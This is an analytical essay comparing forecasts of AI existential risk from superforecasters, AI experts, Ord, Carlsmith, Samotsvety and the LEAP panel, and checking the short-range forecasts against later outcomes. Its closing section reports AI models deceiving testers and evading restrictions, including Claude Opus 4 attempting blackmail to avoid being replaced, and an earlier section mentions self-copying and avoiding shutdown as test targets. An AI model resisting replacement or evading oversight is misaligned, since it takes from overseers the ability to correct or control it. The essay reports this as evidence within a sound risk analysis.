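A superforecaster could give a low estimate either because AGI seems far off or because it seems unlikely to do much harm. The institute tried to separate these reasons in a post-tournament survey that asked participants to assume AGI had arisen by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly as such systems would.

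| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The first row differs from the main results because it covers only people who answered the later survey. Ord's overall estimate is 44 times the 0.225% that these superforecasters gave. If AGI arrives, his one in five is still 20 times their 1%. Assuming AGI therefore narrows the gap only by a factor of about two, so most of the disagreement is about what happens after AGI arrives. Ord's one in five is about seven times their 3% for 2200.

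These conditional figures may be slightly too high as estimates of AI risk, since the question covered human extinction from any cause. That would make the gap after arrival a little larger.

The survey points to the same step in the argument that divided Carlsmith from the superforecasters who reviewed his report. The superforecasters' doubts about progress can explain only part of the gap between their answers and Ord's. Someone who starts from their answers but is now certain that AGI will arrive well before 2070 would still have to revise the superforecasters' view of what AGI would do to reach Ord's estimate.

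### Low probability, high priority

Despite their low estimates, the superforecasters still thought AI risk deserved money and research. Before and after the tournament, the institute asked participants how they would divide three things among the risks: an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world where nobody had yet spent anything on preventing catastrophes. Superforecasters and experts each answered all three questions twice, which gave twelve sets of answers, and AI got the largest share in eleven.

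The exception was how superforecasters divided the $50 billion after the tournament. They gave the most to nuclear risk and the second most to AI, which fits their view that a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 is almost twice as likely as an AI one (4% against 2.13%). Hadshar's explanation is that they thought AI should get less than nuclear risk in total but was underfunded at the time. A donor who accepts the superforecasters' numbers might therefore still fund the same work as one who accepts Ord's, at least until AI is no longer underfunded.

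### Reasons to trust the lower numbers

The best evidence for the lower estimates comes from reciprocal scoring, which measured how well participants predicted what others thought. Superforecasters scored better than experts, and the best scorers in both groups were less worried than their group as a whole. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts gave a median of 0.24%, which was lower than both the 3% for all AI experts and the 0.38% for all superforecasters.

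Hadshar says there is some evidence that people who score well in this way also make accurate short-range forecasts. If the same is true over a century, even 0.38% may be too high.

There are good reasons not to go that far. Superforecasters did better overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a fairly small social group who have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so they may simply know how their friends think. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts, which is mildly to the superforecasters' credit, since the experts might have been expected to predict their own group better. Also, the top fifth of AI experts was only five people.

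The scoring also has a built-in tilt. People tend to assume that others think as they do. In a group whose median is 0.38%, someone who believes the risk is 30% will probably guess too high when predicting the others and get a bad score, even if 30% is correct. If most participants had been very worried, the optimists would have had the bad scores. The correlation between good scores and low estimates is therefore weak evidence about the risk itself. The institute has also since looked for a link between accuracy on the short-range questions and beliefs about existential risk, and found none, as it reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

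### Four months without agreement

The most surprising result was that hardly anyone changed their mind. Two people who respect each other's judgment should normally move closer in their views when they learn that they disagree, and participants in the tournament could also earn money by persuading others.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, published in the International Journal of Forecasting, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest as an explanation that participants were "boundedly rational agents searching for confirmatory evidence", and that this tendency was worse on questions about the distant future because nobody expected to be embarrassed by the answer. In support, they report that participants with very high estimates of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other participants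 would be about the long run.

The second finding is more informative. Someone who overestimates how worried others are has probably been talking mostly to worried people, which supports the critics' charge of insularity. This doesn't show that the person's own estimate is wrong, but it removes any support that came from the mistaken belief that others agreed.

The first finding has an innocent explanation. Someone who thinks that AI will become dangerous only once it surpasses people, and that this is decades away, should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Both groups also lack feedback on their forecasts for 2100, so neither a superforecaster who says 0.38% nor an expert who says 30% is likely to be held accountable for being wrong.

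### Complaints from the participants

Several participants attributed the lack of movement more simply to the poor quality of much of the debate. Some described it in comments on the blog Astral Codex Ten. One said that a teammate thought humanity could die out only if God decided to end the world, and that only about a third of the team joined the discussion. The commenter also seemed to have been counted as a superforecaster without being one. Another saw people give an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, and saw someone forecast that fewer than 100 more humans would ever live.

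A few absurd answers would hardly affect the median of 88 forecasts. It would be more serious if many forecasters made little effort, because the median would then mostly reflect first impressions.

Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster and described the tournament in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, thought that the organisers spread the arguments too thinly over 59 questions. The discussion went on for nearly three months, but he thought it had mostly stopped being useful after a couple of weeks. Many superforecasters suspected that the recent progress in AI was the same sort of hype that had come to nothing before, and McCluskey could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who doubted that an AI could ever understand causes. He referred this person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed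 a mathematical theory of causation, and the problem then seemed solvable.

Others complained about the format. One participant often waited more than a week for replies, and by then had forgotten the details of the forecast. The teammates were about a dozen mostly anonymous people, and everyone communicated in comment threads. Another participant wanted calls because they had never had a discussion in comment threads that changed anyone's mind.

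These accounts come from a few people who chose to write about their experience, so they may not be typical. But they help explain why the two groups failed to converge, and they give some reason to doubt that each group properly considered the other's case before making its final forecasts.

The participants had also seen Ord's estimate before making theirs. The background material on AI extinction listed seven earlier forecasts and survey results. Four were exactly 5%, as one reader of Hadshar's summary noticed, and another was one in ten. A participant who put the risk at 22% thought many others had treated Ord's and Carlsmith's figures as the most pessimistic respectable view and had not wanted to exceed them. Another recalled that about an eighth of their group had used Carlsmith's list of premises with their own numbers. The earlier figures could have pulled the superforecasters' answers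 up and the most worried experts' answers down. In either case, the tournament was not an independent check on the estimates people now compare it with.

The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2024) are public reviews of the working paper that preceded the journal article. The Unjournal later had the AI model Claude compare the working paper with the article. According to that comparison, the reviewers' comments may have prompted some changes, but the final version did not adopt several major suggestions, including a request for further statistical measures and inference.

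That request seems reasonable, given how few AI experts there were. With 29 people, a rough 95% confidence interval for the median runs from the tenth-lowest answer to the tenth-highest. Since at least seven of the 29 gave 0.25% or less, the lower end could be well below 3%. Even this calculation treats the experts as a random sample of their profession, but they had volunteered.

### Skilled forecasters with high estimates

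Some forecasters with good records gave high estimates of AI risk. Samotsvety (2022), a small group whose members mostly joined because of very strong records on public forecasting sites, published its estimates in September, while the XPT was still running. It gave a 25% chance of misaligned AI taking over by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe happened before AI became advanced enough, and a 38% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. The second figure is nearly double Ord's one in five.

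Eleven people answered, and their estimates of takeover ranged from 3% to 91.5%. The group removed the highest and lowest answers to each question and took the geometric mean of the odds for the rest. The 25% takeover estimate is not comparable with the XPT's 0.38%, because an AI takeover need not kill anyone. Samotsvety's 38% is more comparable with the 6% from the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report, and is about six times as high.

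Some members had joined through social connections, and the group knew it leaned towards effective altruism, so it reported separate results for the five people who had not been highly engaged in the movement before joining. They gave 14% for takeover and 23% for existential catastrophe given AGI. Both figures are well below the whole group's, so ties to the movement may account for some of the worry, but they are still at least as high as Ord's.

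However, these five were not outsiders by then, because the group had gone through Carlsmith's report together over several weekly meetings and several of the five had since become more involved in effective altruism. But most members had at least read the report, and about five of the group had some expertise in AI, whereas McCluskey's account suggests that many of the XPT's superforecasters knew much less. Samotsvety's members were too short of time to publish their reasons, so readers cannot check whether they knew something useful or had just persuaded one another.

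### The second attempt

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together a smaller group to discuss only AI. It published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

The study had 22 participants in two groups of 11. The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group consisted of domain experts recommended by people in effective altruism, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

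They forecast the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". Matthews (2024) explains in Vox that such a collapse would keep the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This definition is broader than the XPT's extinction question but narrower than Ord's definition, since it excludes a prosperous world permanently under AI control.

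| Median estimate | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| At the end | 0.12% | 20% |

The concerned group moved much further in percentage points, but the two groups' odds changed by about the same proportion, with the sceptics' rising by a fifth and the concerned group's falling by a quarter. Neither change is large compared with the gap between the groups, which was more than a hundredfold, and many participants said that the arguments in the study were not what had changed their estimates.

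The result is more informative than the XPT's failure to converge, because the institute had dealt with most of the earlier complaints. The groups were small, focused on one subject, and talked to each other. The institute also judged that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. One reader noticed, however, that the sceptics' summary left out the first point the concerned group made about its own position, which was that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely.

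### The questions that might change their minds

The groups also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates. They wanted questions that would mostly be settled by 2030, so that people could learn from the answers before it was too late.

One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown without human help. The sceptics were mostly unmoved by theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would affect them. The concerned group would become less worried if several more years of progress passed without one.

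Among the other important questions, the concerned participants cared most about how alignment research would go, while the sceptics wanted to know whether new lethal technologies would appear and whether AI systems would seek power in harmful ways. AI's near-term economic effects and its progress in many abilities mattered surprisingly little to either group. Both groups would learn a good deal from seeing whether their own peers had changed their minds.

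The answer to one of the top questions would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair of participants. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the question is whether testers will find some dangerous ability by 2030.

| | Chance of the finding | Estimate of catastrophe if it happens | Estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
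| Concerned participant | 50% | 24% | 16% |
| Sceptic | 20% | 0.4% | 0.05% |

A consistent person can't expect a future discovery to move their estimate in a particular direction, because their current estimate should already take that into account. The possible estimates in each row therefore average to the person's current one, 20% for the concerned participant and 0.12% for the sceptic. The gap between the two grows from 19.9 points to 23.6 if the testers find the ability, and shrinks to about 16 if they don't. If the chance of the finding is 35%, halfway between the two people's views, the expected gap is 18.6 points, only about 6% smaller than now.

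Measuring the gap in percentage points can also mislead. In the example, a positive finding more than triples the sceptic's estimate and reduces the ratio of the concerned participant's estimate to the sceptic's from 167 to 60, yet the gap in points grows. A question could therefore be very important to the sceptics and still seem to do little to settle the argument.

Most of the questions will have answers by 2030. The institute leaves open how much to trust the 2100 forecasts of whichever group has been more accurate by then.

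### Different starting points

The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, so they needed a lot of evidence to believe that humanity could die out within decades. The concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived, and thought that people would be in a similar position as soon as AI was much more capable than them. They were also more willing to rely on arguments with several steps.

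One reader of the study suggested that this was to be expected, because predicting a break with the past takes a longer argument than pointing to the past. Another agreed that this was probably the explanation, but said the length of the argument should still count heavily against the concerned group, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had failed to persuade intelligent people chosen for their forecasting records. The second reader added that the people making the argument have a motive to believe it, since they would be among the most important people in history if it were true.

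The second reader is right that a good reason to argue at length does not make a long argument more reliable. But the sceptics' assumption that change is slow also needs defending when the question is whether AI will speed things up, and remaining unmoved after 80 hours does not justify it. Their position is reasonable for somebody who expects clear warnings before AI becomes dangerous, but much less safe if a capable system might behave well until it was likely to win, as Carlsmith feared.

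### A disagreement about when

Both groups expected very capable AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. This supports the conclusion from the XPT's later survey that the groups mainly disagree about what happens after AI reaches that level.

The sceptics' and the concerned group's estimates were also much closer together when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, large falls in population and very low well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

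That question covered a different period and different outcomes. If the danger behind the sceptics' 30% were constant over the thousand years, they should give about a 2.7% chance of one of these outcomes by 2100. They gave only 0.12% for extinction or unrecoverable collapse by then. So they must think most of the danger comes after 2100 or most of the bad outcomes would be less severe, and probably both.

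A large part of the disagreement seems to be about timing. The institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

The sceptics were nearly sure that AI would surpass people at almost all cognitive work by 2100, so it is hard to see why they expected to wait so long. Some argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that many tasks would remain that only people could do. Those are good reasons to expect a delay, but 350 years is longer than the time since the first steam engines. The institute lists the length of this delay as something it has yet to explain. A reader who expects the delay to last only a few decades should think the sceptics' figure for this century is too low, even if the sceptics are right about everything else.

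For longtermists, a permanent catastrophe in 2450 would be almost as bad as one in 2090, because nearly all of the future would be lost either way. The sceptics' answers are therefore less reassuring about humanity's prospects than the 0.12% figure suggests. The answers matter more for deciding what to do now, since people with four centuries to prepare could leave much of the work to later generations, who would know far more about the AI they faced.

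## How the forecasts have fared since 2022

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which compares participants' forecasts with what happened on 38 of the XPT's 172 questions. The tournament covered 59 topics, so the institute is presumably counting each deadline as a separate question. The 38 questions were about nuclear and biological weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

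Four of the AI results surprised both groups. Three were scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models: MATH (problems from mathematics contests), MMLU (multiple-choice exams at up to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth came in July 2025, when AI systems achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The table shows the probability each group had given to each result.

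| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better, though they also gave each of these outcomes less than a 50% chance. McCluskey's complaint that many superforecasters dismissed recent AI progress as hype looks justified.

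In any single row, the experts' probability is two to four times the superforecasters', so someone who had trusted the two groups equally about the pace of AI should now favour the experts by at least 2:1. The four results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, because a model that is good at contest problems is usually good at olympiad problems too. The right ratio is therefore probably much nearer 2:1 than the roughly 65:1 that multiplying the four ratios would give if the results were independent.

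The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better results on AI may partly reflect general optimism about technology as well as knowledge of the subject.

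Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat extrapolating the trend.

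The formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change works well for forecasting the use of nuclear weapons, but very badly for a benchmark on which scores are climbing steeply. The sceptics in the institute's 2023 study started from much the same assumption, that the world usually changes slowly, which is a good rule for most subjects but has so far not held for AI.

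### What is left of the superforecasters' low estimate

The institute found no link between participants' accuracy and how worried they were about existential risk, so the results do not favour either side of the long-range argument. If the most accurate participants had been the least worried, that would have been some reason to trust the low estimates.

The results since 2022 weaken one of the reasons for the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. That estimate depended on how soon they expected powerful AI to arrive and what they expected it to do afterwards. AI has progressed faster than they expected, at least in the abilities that benchmarks measure, but none of the 38 questions tested their expectations about what powerful AI would do once it arrived.

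In the survey that followed the tournament, superforecasters' estimate rose about fourfold, to 1%, when they assumed AGI by 2070, which suggests how much the timing of AGI matters. The increase is large for a donor comparing AI with nuclear war, but 1% is still far below the figures from the AI experts and Ord.

The superforecasters' mistake about pace might also count against their 1%. People who expect AI to improve slowly will expect more time to notice and fix problems, and may carry some of that expectation into their answers even when a question tells them to assume AGI. But forecasts of AI's effect on the wider economy have held up better. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) points out that most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has not been one. The superforecasters may have been wrong about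 how fast AI would learn mathematics and still be right that the world is slow to hand things over to it. The results so far justify trusting their 1% a little less, but not abandoning it.

The next large group of XPT questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Earlier tests and a more worried crowd

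Like the superforecasters, other forecasters have misjudged progress on AI benchmarks. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of progress on MATH, MMLU and two other benchmarks from Hypermind, a forecasting company. A year later, actual performance was at the extreme high end of what the forecasters had thought possible. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored a second year of forecasts, including some by XPT participants.

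According to Sarma and colleagues, the machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, while the superforecasters' estimates were still too low. The best-calibrated forecasts came from Steinhardt and from the public on the forecasting site Metaculus. These results share two benchmarks and some forecasters with the XPT's, but they suggest that superforecasters were slow to learn from a mistake that others corrected.

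A survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, comes closer to testing whether people who worry about AI also forecast it well. The site asked 421 people, mostly its followers, to predict how AI would develop during 2025. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better than people would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. Half expected such machines by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the 2025 predictions with the results.

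| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
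| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The respondents forecast the benchmarks well. The first row makes them look somewhat better than they were, because OpenAI's o3 model reached 24% on FrontierMath around the time of the survey, and some of them will have known. They also had to look only one year ahead, whereas the XPT's participants had to look three. Still, a group of worried people avoided the XPT's large, consistent underestimates, and when they were badly wrong about AI companies' revenue, their forecasts were too low.

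This is some evidence against the charge that people worried about AI hear mainly from each other and exaggerate what it can do. The evidence would be stronger if a comparable group of unworried people had answered the same questions and done worse. Survey respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

The respondents did worse on the last row of the table, where they expected about three times as much public concern as there was. The XPT's most worried participants similarly overestimated how worried other participants were. Such overestimates matter for Ord's one-in-ten estimate, which assumes that people will take the risks more seriously as the technology matures. The public paid AI little more attention in 2025 than in 2024, despite a year of rapid progress. One year is limited evidence, and governments can act without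 public pressure, but anyone who shares Ord's view of the technology might want to allow for a weaker response than he did.

### LEAP and its disputed 23%

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began LEAP, its repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. About 60 superforecasters answer the same questions. The paper's co-authors include Arvind Narayanan, who had argued, together with Kapoor, that probabilities of existential catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. Most of LEAP's questions are about outcomes that can later be checked.

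One of the first questions gave the LEAP panel descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people in most fields. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would be closest to the rapid scenario, but the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose that scenario at the end of 2030.

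Those are different questions. Someone could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. For an expert who reasons consistently, the expected share is

share = P(rapid) × (share choosing "rapid" if it is) + P(not rapid) × (share choosing "rapid" if it is not)

The table shows what an answer of 23% would imply under some invented assumptions about the panel.

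| Panelists choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Panelists choosing "rapid" if it is not | Implied chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 80% | 0% | 29% |
| 80% | 10% | 19% |
| 80% | 20% | 5% |

The original wording is correct only in the first case, where everyone on the panel recognises what has happened. Readers pointed out the problem, and within about three weeks the institute changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The description is now accurate, but the experts' real beliefs can't be recovered by rewording it. At least one superforecaster admitted answering as though the question asked for a probability, and others probably did the same.

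The institute had a sensible reason for the odd wording. People will probably disagree in 2030 about how rapid progress has been, so a direct question would have no agreed answer to score, whereas a panel vote can be scored. Karger also replied that the report's five main findings each had several pieces of supporting evidence and that the problem had no large effect on them. That is fair, but this was among the most interesting of the survey's 18 questions for anyone worried about catastrophe, and the survey would have been better if it had asked for both numbers.

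A second complaint was that even the slow scenario assumed a lot, including AI that could do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. Some readers thought this far too ambitious for a minimum, while some panelists thought AI could already do it, so they will mean different things by the same forecast.

Good Judgment, a company that runs a team of superforecasters, objected to how the institute reported a later wave. The institute's February 2026 summary called superforecasters the most bullish group on automated forecasting, with a median prediction that AI would beat them on the ForecastBench test by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argued that the summary differed greatly from the full report. An AI model matched superforecasters on the test in July 2026.

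### A Millennium problem, eleven years early

Some of the forecasts that the LEAP panel made in the summer of 2025 can already be checked. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030, and only 23% of experts expected it to reach 90%. According to Todd, who is on the panel, the best score was 94% by September 2026. Todd also reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and that the companies passed $100 billion in July.

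Between August and September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, another of the Millennium Prize Problems. These are seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000, and mathematicians had solved one by the time of the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

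In September 2026, a year after the survey closed, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. This was consistent with the experts' 60% forecast for 2040, but it came earlier than they expected. A straight line between their figures for 2030 and 2040 reaches 50% in about 2037 or 2038, roughly eleven years after the solution was published. The researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey were further off, with a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind.

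A crude baseline for the panel's figures is the past rate of one solution in 25 years, or 4% a year. If that rate had continued, the chance of another solution would have been about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The median expert gave almost exactly the first two numbers. In effect, the panel forecast that over the next five years AI would contribute to solving these problems at about the same rate as all the world's mathematicians had since 2000.

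In their written reasons, panelists with high forecasts often mentioned that the head of Google DeepMind had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. They were right about the problem but wrong about which company would solve it. Panelists with low forecasts thought that these problems needed new concepts, which current AI could not produce however good it became at olympiad questions. Others pointed to the rule that at least two years must pass between publication and a prize, so some of the low figures for 2027 and 2030 reflected this waiting period rather than doubts about AI.

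LEAP grades probabilities with the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. If the institute accepts the solution, an expert who gave 10% by 2027 will score (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81. One such score is weak evidence of poor calibration, because about one in ten events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 10% should happen. But the misses on FrontierMath, revenue and the Millennium problem are all in the same direction, as the XPT's were.

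### What the panel changed its mind about

LEAP repeated an early question for the first time in Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The question uses Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Panelists estimated the probability that AI would be at each level in 2040.

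| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts and closed half the gap between the two groups, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The level that superforecasters most often rated likeliest rose from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". This is more movement in nine months than the XPT's participants showed in four, and it seems to have come from watching AI improve rather than from arguments.

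Superforecasters now expect AGI slightly sooner than experts do. Both groups gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. If that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts.

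Those dates assume that AGI arrives this century. Superforecasters gave an 80% chance that it does and, if it does, an even chance that it comes by 2047, which makes a 40% chance by 2047 overall. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report in 2023 had given 40% by 2070. The people and definitions differ, so the 23-year difference is only a rough guide to how far superforecasters as a group have moved, but it is large enough that some of the shift is surely real.

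Forecasters may still be underestimating the pace of progress. In Wave 8 of the survey, they predicted the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median superforecaster predicted 3.5 hours and the median expert 3.4. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR reported a model that could manage 3.1 hours.

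Superforecasters have raised their estimates of AI's power considerably, but about 70% of them thought its effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public. They evidently still expect people to stay in control of it.

### Forecasts of an AI catastrophe in 2026

In Wave 9, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panelists were asked for the chance that AI would directly cause a global catastrophe, defined nearly as in the XPT as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. They gave one estimate assuming slow progress by 2030 and another assuming rapid progress. The first two rows of the table show the experts' medians, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The third row, which assumes nothing about progress, is from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

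| Experts' median chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress by 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress by 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

The 10% in the second row does not confirm Ord's one in ten. It assumes rapid progress, and the outcome is not extinction and may not be an existential catastrophe, since up to nine tenths of humanity might survive and rebuild. It also leaves out a takeover in which few people die, which Ord would count. In the XPT, AI experts thought extinction by 2100 was a quarter as likely as a catastrophe of this size. If the same ratio holds here, the experts' 10% would imply about a 2.5% chance of extinction given rapid progress.

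The experts' estimate for this century is five times as high if AI progress is rapid. Their written reasons were mostly that faster progress leaves governments and everyone else less time to adapt. This makes the pattern of underestimated progress more worrying. By the experts' reasoning, anyone who thinks the rapid scenario is coming true should use a figure nearer 10% than 5%.

The unconditional 5% from LEAP's experts is less than half the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave for the same kind of catastrophe in 2022, even though AI has since advanced faster than expected. This is probably because the two projects recruited differently. The XPT's experts had volunteered for a tournament about existential risk, and many had ties to effective altruism, whereas LEAP chose prominent people from several professions. The difference supports critics who say the estimate depends on who is asked. But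 LEAP's experts still gave more than twice the 2.13% that the XPT's superforecasters gave, so the concern remained even in a less committed group.

The summary of Wave 9 does not give the superforecasters' medians for this question, so it doesn't show whether they have grown more worried as AI has impressed them more. It does give their forecast for a smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, compared with 62% for the experts. Panelists were mostly thinking of errors in critical infrastructure, cyberattacks and military systems.

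Any catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would also count as one of these smaller disasters. The experts' median forecasts were 2% for a catastrophe by 2050 and 62% for a smaller disaster. Dividing the first by the second suggests that they see about a 3% chance of a catastrophe by then if a smaller disaster happens, though dividing medians is only approximate. Like the superforecasters, they seem to think that harm is likely and that people will usually contain it. Some wrote that smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a catastrophe happened.

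The institute has also begun to collect forecasts from AI models. On 10 September 2026, the median forecast of four leading models was a 6% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, both more than double the experts' figures. The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Their record on short-range questions is now about as good as the superforecasters', and has the same limitation. They were presumably trained on most of the human estimates, so their agreement with any of those estimates is weak support for it.

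### Misconduct in tests

The behaviour of AI models provides another kind of evidence. Developers and government testers reported deception and attempts to get round restrictions in both 2025 and 2026. For example, in a fictional scenario that Anthropic described in May 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it. Ord was relying on theory when he wrote in 2020 that a capable system would have reason to resist its makers. That part of the argument is now much harder to dismiss as speculation.

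In Carlsmith's model, this evidence bears mainly on alignment difficulty, the premise that safe agents are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, to which he gave 40%. Misconduct in a test does not establish the premise, because developers may find the fault and correct it easily. If it did, raising the 40% to 100% with everything else unchanged, Carlsmith's total would go from 5% to about 13%. The superforecasters had already given this premise 58%, so the same change would raise the product of their six estimates only from 0.2% to 0.36%. Their total is low because of the later premises, about whether misbehaving AI could do enormous damage and then permanently disempower humanity, and a blackmail attempt in a test provides little evidence about those.

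Such tests can't show how frequent catastrophes would be either, because testers design the scenarios to provoke bad behaviour. Engineers likewise crash cars on purpose, so the share of crash-test dummies damaged is not the death rate on the roads. Testers did catch the misconduct, which is somewhat reassuring, but it is somewhat worrying that they would have missed any that the models managed to hide.

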